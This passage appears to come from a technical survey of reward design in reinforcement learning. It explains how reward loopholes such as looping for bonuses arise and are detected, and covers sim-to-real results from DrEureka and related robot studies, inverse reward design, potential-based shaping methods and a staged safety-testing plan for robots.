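Reading the reward code is the easiest way to look for loopholes. The designer should check whether the agent can collect any positive term repeatedly without getting closer to finishing the task. A bonus b collected every k steps has a discounted value of b/(1 − γᵏ) over an unlimited episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 every ten steps is worth about 1.05, slightly more than a single reward of 1 for success. Terms that give reward only while the task is unfinished need particular care, because the agent loses that reward when it succeeds.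 Reading the code works less well when the reward is a sum of many smooth terms, because the loophole may lie in how they combine.

The designer can also calculate the reward for invented good and bad trajectories, without training an agent. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving rewards, comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Most people would prefer the parked car, but the crash had the higher return under seven of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both returns. Unlike CARD's ranking test, which needs stored episodes, this comparison can include failures that no agent has produced yet.

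A further calculation shows how much risk a reward tolerates. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and find the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns 5 points for progress and loses 50, and staying parked earns nothing. Driving and parking then score the same on average when the car completes a fraction p = 45/55 of its trips, or 4.5 successful trips for each crash. Including the half trip before the crash, that is one collision every 50 kilometres. A car that crashes less often than this scores higher by driving than by staying parked, even though the penalty for a crash is five times the reward for a complete trip. Raising the break-even point to one crash per 100,000 kilometres would require a penalty of about 100,000 points.

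Under even the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 in the United States, based on a rough estimate of their crash rate, and still count as acceptable. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, to which road standards don't apply.

An agent that still drives badly may learn from a huge penalty never to drive at all. Knox and colleagues say designers can avoid this by starting with a reasonably good policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. The final reward then reflects the right tolerance for risk.

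To investigate a suspicious behaviour, they recommend comparing the recorded trajectory with one that omits the behaviour but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. In the corridor, adding one detour back to A raises the return from 1.06 to 1.15. The comparison exposes the fault even if no agent has ever travelled in circles.

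### Agreement with human rankings

For tasks in which people can rank behaviour but not write a formula for it, the designer can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. This is the measure that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposed. A person chooses the better trajectory in each of several pairs, and the designer checks which one has the higher return under the reward. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's τ:

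(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. With 15 pairs, no ties and two disagreements, it is 11/15, or about 0.73.

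Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of clips, with an expert's preferences and each clip's return under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents with each participant's final reward.

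Agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials when their designer had seen the coefficient and in 20% when the designer had not. Participants who saw it also reported about 30% less mental workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test), but the standard errors were 18 and 20 points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The expert was one of the researchers. The other five participants could have counted the agreements themselves, so the gain presumably came from having a single figure to improve.

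The coefficient measures agreement only on the clips in the set, and it counts a trivial disagreement as much as a catastrophic one. With 14 agreements out of 15 it is 0.87, even if the one mistake is to prefer throwing the package. The designer should therefore include scripted exploits among the clips and look at each disagreement. Muslimani and colleagues drew their clips from agents trained with different rewards to get varied behaviour, which should also bring some exploits into the set.

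### Training past the search budget

The most direct test is to train with the selected reward for several times as long as the search did and record R and F at regular intervals.

| Return under R | Task score F | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises or stays high | The agent has not found a harmful loophole so far |
| Rises | Falls | The agent has found behaviour that pays under R but fails the task |
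| Falls | Falls | Training has become unstable |
| Stays low | Stays low | The agent is stuck or the reward gives too little guidance |

Recording only F would make the second and third rows look alike, although one needs a new reward and the other needs different training settings. Knox and colleagues found this problem in the driving literature. Eight of the studies they examined closely used shaped rewards, but only three of those reported the return. In most of the others, it was hard to tell how much the reward contributed to collisions and how much poor learning did.

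The test should use several seeds, because one agent may miss a loophole that another finds. The experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt also suggest strengthening the agent in other ways, with a larger network, finer actions or less noise in its observations. A variant that needs less compute starts training from a scripted policy that exploits the reward. If training preserves the exploit, the designer has found a fault in the reward without waiting for an agent to discover the exploit by chance.

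A long run without a drop in F is reassuring only about agents as capable as the one trained in that run. Some failures may also not affect F, so the designer should plot quantities that F leaves out, such as peak contact force, from the same run.

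## Moving from the simulator to a physical robot

Longer training and direct comparisons of rewards can expose loopholes, but if they run in the same simulator as the search, they share its errors. *SimEX* (2026), which introduces a coding agent that develops robot skills through simulated experiments, explains that a simulator cannot exactly reproduce real perception, geometry or contact forces. A learning agent can come to depend on these errors. For example, if a simulated foot slides across the floor too easily, the agent may learn to drag its feet, which will trip a real robot.

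The task score F may also leave out effects that matter only on hardware. A simulated motor can usually run at full torque for hours, whereas a real one heats up and its gears wear. If F measures only speed, a reward that spares the motors gains no advantage in the search by doing so.

### DrEureka step by step

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, extended Eureka to physical robots. They relied on domain randomisation, which means varying physical parameters such as friction and mass during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. The aim is to choose a reward R and a set of ranges T that maximise

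F_real(A(M, T, R))

where M is the simulator, A is the training procedure and F_real is the score on the real robot. Training uses only M, so the method has to choose R and T without measuring F_real:

1. GPT-4 runs a Eureka search with a safety instruction added to the task description.
2. The system tests the resulting policy under altered physics to find out how far each parameter can move before the policy fails.
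3. GPT-4 chooses which parameters to vary and over what ranges. It does this 16 times.
4. PPO trains new policies under each of the 16 sets of ranges, using the selected reward.

### The safety instruction

One task was to make a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, run at 2 metres per second. The safety instruction was to keep the movement steady, the torso about 0.34 metres high, the body level, the leg motion smooth and the joints within their limits. The selected reward multiplies five terms, one each for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The height term is e^(−5 × height error in metres), so a robot whose torso is 10 centimetres too low loses 39% of its reward at any speed.

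Ma and colleagues also ran the search without the safety instruction. They compared the two rewards without domain randomisation, so the randomisation ranges could not affect the result.

| Safety instruction | Speed in the simulator | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| No | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot moved on three of its feet and dragged its hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. F would have scored this policy higher than the safer one, because F gives e^(−(v − 2)²/0.25) per step at speed v and has no term for posture, torque or heat. At steady speeds, the dragging gait would score 0.89 per step and the safer gait 0.70.

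The experiment compares only two selected rewards, and a second search without the instruction might have found a better gait. The experiment still shows that the simulated score can rank two policies in the wrong order.

The instruction contains human expertise, including details as specific as the height of the torso, and it only affects how the language model writes rewards. The search still ranks the rewards by F, so it can select one with weak safety terms. In a second task, a robot hand had to rotate a cube, and the prompt specified a smooth and steady policy. The selected reward penalises movement of the cube and unusual finger positions, but not abrupt actions or torque. The human-written reward for the same task penalises torque and the work done by the motors.

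Safety terms can also prevent learning. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) describes a reward that failed for a simulated humanoid. Forward speed earns up to 3.5 points per step, multiplied by terms for upright posture and heading. If each posture term can reach 1, a robot that stands still collects 2.3 points per step. A robot that tries to walk risks losing 8 points for ending the episode early, plus up to 8 for being too low, so it may never try walking enough to discover that it earns more.

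### Testing and choosing the physics ranges

To find usable ranges, Ma and colleagues ran the policy from the reward search while changing one parameter at a time and keeping the others at their defaults. They set each parameter's limits to the lowest and highest values at which the policy still met the success criterion. For the Go1, this narrowed the range for motor strength from 0–2 times the default to 0.5–2 times, and the range for added mass from ±10 to ±5.

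These limits describe what the policy tolerates in the simulator, which may differ from what it will meet in reality. For instance, the friction range started at 0, but no real robot could start running on a frictionless floor. Changing one parameter at a time also misses combinations, such as weak motors with a heavy load.

GPT-4 then narrowed the ranges further. One of its 16 sets had friction from 0.5 to 5, to cover surfaces such as tiles and grass, and motor strength from 0.75 to 1.75.

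### Trials on real robots

The Go1 ran on a 5-metre track. The first row below uses a reward and ranges that people designed for the same robot. The next five rows use the DrEureka reward with other ranges.

| Reward and ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka reward, no randomisation | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
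| Full ranges from the physics test | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Random ranges within those limits | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's ranges without the physics test | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best set | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

With the human-designed ranges, the policy trained on the model-written reward ran at 1.35 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the policy trained on the human-written reward, so most of DrEureka's advantage on the track came from the ranges. The human-written reward was also designed to train a policy that can run at many speeds, but Ma and colleagues tested that policy at only one speed.

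Without the physics test, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's power cutoff. The researchers counted all 15 as zero, so the average of 0.09 comes from the one remaining policy, which ran at about 1.4 metres per second.

The average result of the 16 sets is a fairer figure than the best result, because the researchers identified the best set by running all of them on the robot. The best set's lead of 0.17 metres per second over the average could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no way to choose a policy before the hardware trials. They could not choose by comparing simulated scores, because each policy had trained under different physics.

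In the cube task, a LEAP hand had 20 seconds to turn the cube as far as possible. The human-designed policy turned it by 3.24 radians and never dropped it. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians but held the cube for only 16.3 seconds on average. The best one reached 9.39 radians, 2.9 times the human-designed result, without dropping the cube. The simulator sometimes produced extreme rotation speeds, so the task score F did not increase for speeds above 0.25 radians per second. Without that cap, the search could have selected a reward function because its policy exploited the error.

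The last task, balancing on a yoga ball, had no human-designed settings for comparison. The simulator treated the soft ball as rigid, yet the robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 in simulation. In the laboratory, a person held the robot on a horizontal leash. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot balanced for more than four minutes.

### Inverse reward design

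Domain randomisation prepares a robot for conditions that someone thought to vary. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address conditions the designer did not anticipate. They treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and rely on it only in the environment for which the designer wrote it.

"Inverse Reward Design" uses the main example of a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. The designer's test maps contain no lava, so the reward does not mention it. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight through lava when it first encounters some.

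The reward for a route is a weighted sum w·φ, where φ counts features such as cells of dirt, grass and lava. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights the designer really wants, and φ̃ the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment. The model assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

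A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. This sum prevents a true reward from looking likely merely because it gives every behaviour a high value.

No training route crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and under every alternative reward. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z, and the reward provides the robot with no information about that weight.

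To account for this uncertainty, the robot samples possible true rewards and chooses the route with the highest worst-case score. Suppose that each dirt cell is worth −1 point and that a lava cell could be worth −5, −1 or +3 with equal probability. A direct route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, and a detour crosses eight dirt cells.

| Way of judging the routes | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
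|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward, lava worth 0 | −4 | −8 | Direct |
| Average over possible rewards | −6 | −8 | Direct |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 | Detour |

Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid a risk that it would ignore if it averaged over the possible rewards. The same caution would also make it avoid an unfamiliar cell worth +3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a pot of gold and suggest having the robot ask the designer in such cases.

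"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward from the written one entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings, because the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

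A harder version of the test replaced the terrain labels with 50 raw measurements per cell. The inference still worked well when the reward was a weighted sum of these measurements. Robots that used the inference and robots that followed the written reward both did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the robots that followed the written reward. The inference did worse because it relied on the classifier's output, which is not a linear function of the measurements.

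### Whether the inference fits a reward chosen by search

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer judges behaviour by the true objective. In a reward search, behaviour is scored with F, so the selected reward is mainly evidence about F, which the designer already knows. It would make more sense to treat F as the written reward, and the designer's choice of F as evidence about the intended task. The search logs could help in inferring that task, because they already contain the behaviour of policies trained under dozens of rewards.

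A greater obstacle is that many hardware failures involve quantities that were present in the simulator but missing from F. The Go1's hip dragged along the ground during training, so φ̃ would include that contact. The inference would then imply that the designer had accepted the contact, and might even imply that the designer wanted it. The method protects against lava because lava never appeared in training, so it does not protect against excessive force that occurred throughout training.

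Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear and that the designer's errors are not systematic. Model-written rewards are often nonlinear programs, and one language model can repeat the same mistake in all of its candidates. In a narrower, practical use, the robot could keep a record of the conditions in the simulator and slow down or stop when it meets something outside them.

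### Hardware results from 2025 and 2026

In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Eureka-style searches to train a robot hand with touch sensors to rotate objects. They first trained a policy in simulation with full information about the object, then trained a second policy to imitate it using only touch and joint positions. They ran the second policy on the real hand without further training. The simulated results below are for objects heavier than those used in training.

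| Source of the reward | Rotations, simulated | Rotations, real | Seconds before failure, simulated | Seconds before failure, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.94 | 0.99 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.35 | 1.18 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3.38 | 1.28 | 19.8 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.32 | 1.37 | 22.7 | 25.1 |

All three model-written rewards produced more rotations than the human-written one, both in simulation and on the real hand, but the simulation results did not show which would be best on the real hand. The human-written reward was the most stable in simulation and the least stable on the real hand. Field and colleagues suspect that the soft sensors on the real fingers gave smoother signals than the rigid ones in the simulator, and that this helped the faster policies correct a slipping grip.

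The model-written rewards did worse than the human one in 7 of 18 comparisons across six combinations of hand orientation and rotation axis, which the averages do not show. Many generated rewards also failed in simulation. With Eureka's original prompt, none of the five language models tested solved the task. With the improved prompt, 84% of episodes counted as solved for GPT-4o and 10 to 31% for the others.

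In *ELEVATE*, Liu, Corcodel and Zhao (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write and revise rewards for a four-legged robot with an arm. The robot learned to brace its front feet against a wall to reach a high rack. The physical robot fetched a bottle from the rack in 18 of 20 trials and placed one there in 16 of 20, compared with 99.6% and 98.4% in simulation. With so few trials, the true success rates could be as low as 68% and 56%.

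In both failed attempts to fetch the bottle, the bottle slipped from the gripper as the robot dropped back to the floor. The robot had learned this descent in an earlier task that required it only to reach targets, not to land gently while holding an object. Most of the other failures happened because the gripper accidentally touched something while picking up the bottle. People supplied the domain randomisation and the general penalties for rough movement, so the trials provide little evidence about whether a language model can write these itself.

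Other papers report problems before testing on hardware, or without testing on it. *MimicAgent* (2026) describes generated rewards as brittle and often inconsistent with the instruction, especially for unusual robots such as wheeled quadrupeds. Its method instead uses a language model to generate rough movements for the robot to imitate. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports only simulation results and acknowledges that transfer to a real robot is unproven.

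### Tests before a robot runs near people

A sensible order starts with tests that cannot hurt anyone and adds one source of danger at a time:

1. **Repeat the simulated tests and record physical loads.** After retraining with new seeds and a second algorithm, the designer logs peak torque, estimated motor heat and contact force. The simulated arm that scratched a patient with more than 3 kilonewtons should fail here, whatever its score.

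2. **Apply the reward to recordings from the real robot.** A person steers the robot through successful and failed attempts, and the designer checks that the successes earn more. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes such a test on a mobile robot with arms. Rewards written without special guidance ranked a success above a failure about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Guided rewards did so about 96.5% of the time. The test needs no learned policy on the robot, so it cannot show whether training will exploit the reward.

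3. **Vary the physics.** The designer changes parameters singly and in combination, including sensor delay and errors, and rejects policies that fail close to the measured values of the real robot.

4. **Run the robot on a support, with nobody in reach.** Low limits on torque and speed, and a power cutoff that works independently of the policy, should be in place from the first trial. The 15 dangerous policies in the DrEureka experiment show why.

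5. **Run it freely in an empty, enclosed area.** Long runs reveal heat and wear that a 20-second trial misses. The designer should fix the policy and the number of trials beforehand, and retest any policy chosen for its hardware results. Twenty trials without a failure still allow a true failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

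6. **Replace people with instrumented dummies.** These should move unpredictably, block the robot's path and measure the force of each contact.

7. **Admit informed volunteers, at a distance first.** Force and speed limits stay outside the learned policy, and someone with an emergency stop watches every run. Any change to the reward, the policy or the robot's hardware sends the robot back to the earliest test that the change could affect.

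## Rewards that keep a guarantee, and what they cost

Looking for loopholes after a search has selected a reward takes many training runs, and some loopholes go unnoticed. A designer can instead restrict how the reward uses the language model's knowledge, so that this knowledge affects how fast the agent learns but not which policies are optimal. The language model then supplies only shaping, which is added to an original reward that the agent can train on, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In a search like Eureka, the task score F could often serve as the original reward.

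### Potentials from a language model

The language model can contribute a potential Φ instead of a complete reward. In *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) asked language models for plans in small grid worlds and games and turned the plans into potentials. For longer tasks, the models planned in sub-goals, such as picking up a key and opening a door, and a state's potential was the number of sub-goals completed. For shorter tasks, the models listed individual moves, and each move in the plan had its own potential.

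Without help, the language models produced a valid list of moves in only two of 12 combinations of model and grid world. A program that rejected impossible moves improved this, but it required the rules of the environment, and even then only GPT-3.5 solved the grid with a key and a door. Sub-goals worked better. Even when the plan covered only one sub-goal, agents learned faster than they did without reward shaping, whereas incomplete lists of moves did not help.

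For sub-goals, the paper gives the shaping reward as Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which omits the discount factor γ and so loses the guarantee. Suppose an agent has completed three of four sub-goals, so its potential is 3. Completing the fourth gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, where the potential is 0. With γ = 0.95 in the formula, waiting gives −0.15 per step, or a discounted total of −3 if the agent waits forever, while finishing immediately gives 1 − 3 = −2. Finishing is better by 1, as it is under the original reward. Without γ, waiting gives 0 and finishing still gives −2, so the agent does best by never finishing. The agents in the experiments still learned faster than unshaped ones, so the omission did no visible harm there.

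Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, built the potential during training. A vision-language model looks at pairs of images from the agent's own attempts and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network r learns to predict these choices, and the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 σ(r(s))

where σ squeezes r(s) into the range from 0 to 1. States that end an episode have a potential of zero. Because the potential stays below the goal reward of 1, reaching the goal always gives a positive reward. In the sub-goal example, the final step gives −2 even with the correct formula, which could teach an inexperienced agent to avoid the goal until it learns that waiting is worse.

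Müller and Kudenko also tested the same kind of network without the potential form, adding r directly to the goal reward, whereas the earlier method RL-VLM-F uses r as the reward itself. They trained five agents per method on each of seven simulated robot-arm tasks. Both versions beat the plain goal reward at opening a window and a microwave. For pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, the direct version interfered with learning, while the potential still helped. On the button task, agents learned faster with the potential than with the benchmark's human-designed reward.

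The accuracy of the image comparisons does not explain this pattern, so a designer could not have predicted from accuracy alone where the direct version would work. The vision-language models picked the right image in 55% of pairs for the window and 70% for the burner, yet the direct version worked for the window and failed for the burner. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the model with a program that always picked the wrong image, and agents using the potential still learned to open a door.

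This comparison involved a learned network rather than reward code. Bhambri and colleagues compared their potentials with unshaped agents and with partial plans. Wang and colleagues did not test a potential in any of the five conditions of their main experiment. None of these three studies measures how much a search like Eureka would gain or lose if the language model wrote potentials instead of free-form rewards.

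### Converting an arbitrary bonus

Many bonuses reward particular actions and are hard to restate as potentials by hand. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed an automatic conversion called dynamic potential-based advice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, later found an error in its proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020).

The method learns a potential for each pair of state and action from the negative of the bonus B. After every step, it makes the update

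Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

where β is a learning rate and a′ is the next action. The agent receives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as its shaping reward. Once Φ has settled, the bracket averages zero, so the shaping reward averages B. The agent therefore receives the bonus it would have had anyway, but in potential form.

A potential of this kind shifts each action's value by −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. The 2015 proof used the initial potential as the shift, which implied that the agent could skip this step if Φ started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the shift equals the current potential, so the original claim holds only for the agent's first action.

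In the five-cell corridor with the bonus of 0.2 for entering B, an agent that goes in and out of B forever gets a shaped return of 2.05, and the potential of its first move settles at −2.05. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets a shaped return of 1.06, and the potential of its first move settles at −0.20. Without the correction, the loop has the higher return. Adding the potentials back gives 0 for the loop and 0.86 for the direct walk, which are their returns under the plain goal reward.

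Behboudian and colleagues tested both versions on a four-cell grid, with an adviser that rewarded moves away from the goal. The original method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected one did. With good advice, however, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential keeps falling as the agent collects bonuses, so the value the agent adds back is more negative than the one used to compute the rewards it learned from. This discourages the moves the adviser recommends.

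They therefore proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone and uses the advice only to choose actions. The agent learns Q from the original reward and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The agent then learns only from the original reward, so it can still converge to an optimal policy. Good advice sped up learning on a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task, and the agent on the small grid still found the best policy when given bad advice. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the weight faded over 50 episodes for good advice and five for bad. A designer who doesn't know whether the language model's advice is good would have to guess the value of C.

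### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Exploration bonuses cause a further difficulty because they often depend on the agent's history, for example on how often it has visited a state. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses by having the agent repay them. In an episode of N steps, their method PBIM pays each bonus Fₙ as usual until the last step, where it subtracts

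Σₙ γⁿ⁺¹⁻ᴺ Fₙ

summed over all earlier steps, numbered from n = 0. The exponent is zero or negative, so the agent repays early bonuses with interest, which offsets the discounting. In a corridor episode of 20 moves, an agent that keeps going in and out of B collects ten bonuses of 0.2 and repays 3.49 on the last move. Discounted to the start, both amounts are worth 1.32.

The guarantee holds if the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ does not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. Ordinary state potentials meet this condition if the final potential Φ_N is zero. PBIM meets it if episodes end and no bonus depends on later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet the requirement on later actions, but empowerment bonuses, which reward states where the agent's future actions have more influence, do not.

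Repaying everything at the end can mislead a learner, because the last step then brings a large penalty. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each payment, which they call normalising. They also generalise the method to other repayment schedules:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ mₜ,ᵢ Fᵢ

Here i runs from 0 to t, and mₜ,ᵢ is the share of bonus i subtracted from the agent's reward at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and none may be subtracted before the agent receives that bonus.

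They tested these schedules on the eight-by-eight grid with a key and a door. The agent trained for 10 million steps and received a bonus that shrank with each visit to the same position. The results below are for the largest bonus, at a discount factor of 0.995.

| Exploration bonus | Training steps to converge | Moves per episode at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
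| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

With the plain bonus, the agent learned to find the goal but also to delay reaching it so that it could collect more bonuses. Subtracting the bonus after one or ten steps led to faster learning and shorter routes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a smaller bonus, the plain bonus changed the best policy less often. In that setting, the normalised version with subtraction at the end converged after 1.67 million steps, slightly later than the plain bonus at 1.46 million. These comparisons favour the guaranteed forms overall, but the bonus was a simple visit count designed by people, and the figures come from 16 parallel processes rather than repeated training runs.

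The advantage disappeared in a harder environment, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PBIM, delayed repayment and PIES all failed to beat the plain exploration bonus in agents trained on this game. An agent in such a game needs the bonus for a long time, but these methods cancel it or fade it out.

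Their alternative, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would alter the agent's choice. Suppose the best action in state s is worth V(s) under the original reward and a worse action is worth Q(s, a). An added reward F leaves the worse action in second place as long as

F + γV_I(s′) − V_I(s) < V(s) − Q(s, a)

where V_I is the highest added return available to an agent that still behaves optimally under the original reward. If F exceeds this limit, ADOPS lowers it to just below. It raises F where the added reward would put the agent off an optimal action.

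ADOPS allows some rewards that no potential can produce. At B in the corridor, turning back lowers the discounted return from the goal reward by 0.088. A bonus of 0.09 for re-entering B arrives one move later, so discounting reduces it to 0.086 and the agent still heads for the goal. A bonus of 0.10 is worth 0.095 after discounting, which is enough to make the agent turn back. Potential-based shaping would cancel both bonuses over the loop, whereas ADOPS could leave the smaller one unchanged. Forbes and colleagues report that ADOPS beat the plain exploration bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. But the exact rule requires the true optimal values, and a working program has only neural-network estimates, which may be wrong early in training.

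### Learning how far to trust an added reward

A designer can also keep a free-form reward and let the system learn how much weight it deserves. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version in which the agent trains on

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a)

where r is the original reward, F here is the added reward rather than the task score, and z is a learned weight for each state and action. Training has two nested loops. The inner loop improves the policy under r′, and the outer loop adjusts z to raise the policy's return under r. This is the reward design problem again, except that the search covers only the weights.

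*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) develops this approach and also adapts the discount factor. It proves that there is a learned reward and discount factor that reproduce the policy update the original reward would have given. In one proof, the discount factor is zero and the reward for an action is its long-run value under the original reward, corrected for how often the agent visits each state. In principle, such a system can therefore learn to ignore bad advice. According to the paper, however, the chosen form of reward may be unable to represent this solution, or the optimisation may not find it.

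This is weaker than a preservation guarantee because the only protection is the measured return. With the corridor bonus of 0.2, any constant weight above 0.46 makes looping the best policy. If the inner loop trains long enough for the agent to discover that policy, the return under r drops to zero and the outer loop can lower the weight. If training stops earlier, a weight of 1 looks as good as a weight of 0.4.

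### What a guarantee does not cover

Potentials cannot express a lasting preference. Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to press gently and gives states with high contact force a low potential. The arm loses reward when it starts to press hard and gets it back when it lets go, so pressing hard carries no net penalty. The same applies to torque, energy use and posture. If these matter, they have to be in the original reward, which the guarantee covers.

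The guarantee also applies to optimal policies, which training may never reach. Training failed to reach one when the agent's exploration bonus was subtracted at the end without normalising. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024), which builds potentials from language models' knowledge, warns that a potential can slow learning as well as speed it up.

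The potential must also be zero when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose corridor episodes end after 20 moves, C has a potential of 3, and the designer sets the potential to zero at the goal but not at the time limit. An agent that moves back and forth and ends in C keeps 0.95²⁰ × 3 = 1.08, more than the 0.86 for walking to the goal.

If the potential changes during training, the amount the agent loses on leaving a state must still match the amount it gained on entering. Müller and Kudenko recalculate all stored rewards whenever they update the potential network, so that every stored step uses the same version. They cite a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko for changing potentials, but *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that this proof doesn't cover episodes that end.

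### Choosing between a guarantee and free form

A guaranteed form is better when the original reward describes the task well but is too sparse to learn from quickly, as is often the case for opening a drawer or reaching a goal in a maze. The case for it is stronger if the policy will keep learning after deployment or if other people will reuse the reward with stronger agents, since both give an agent more time to find a loophole. A state potential is the simplest option and should be tried first. If the language model can only suggest bonuses, the designer can use them with delayed repayment or PIES, but should compare the agent's learning speed with an unshaped agent's.

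Free-form rewards selected by measured performance are defensible when agents learn too slowly from rewards that keep a guarantee, or when no original reward exists because only a judge can rate the behaviour. They are safest when the designer needs a single policy, stops training after selection and can test that policy thoroughly on measures the search did not use. A faulty reward then does limited damage, because no agent will be trained on it afterwards.

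A designer can also combine the two by training with a free-form reward first, then fading it out and continuing on the original reward alone. The agent still gets the early help, and if the original reward is dense enough for it to keep learning, it can unlearn loops and detours. But fading removes every term of the free-form reward, including any penalty for force or jerky movement, so the designer has to move those penalties into the original reward before the fading starts.
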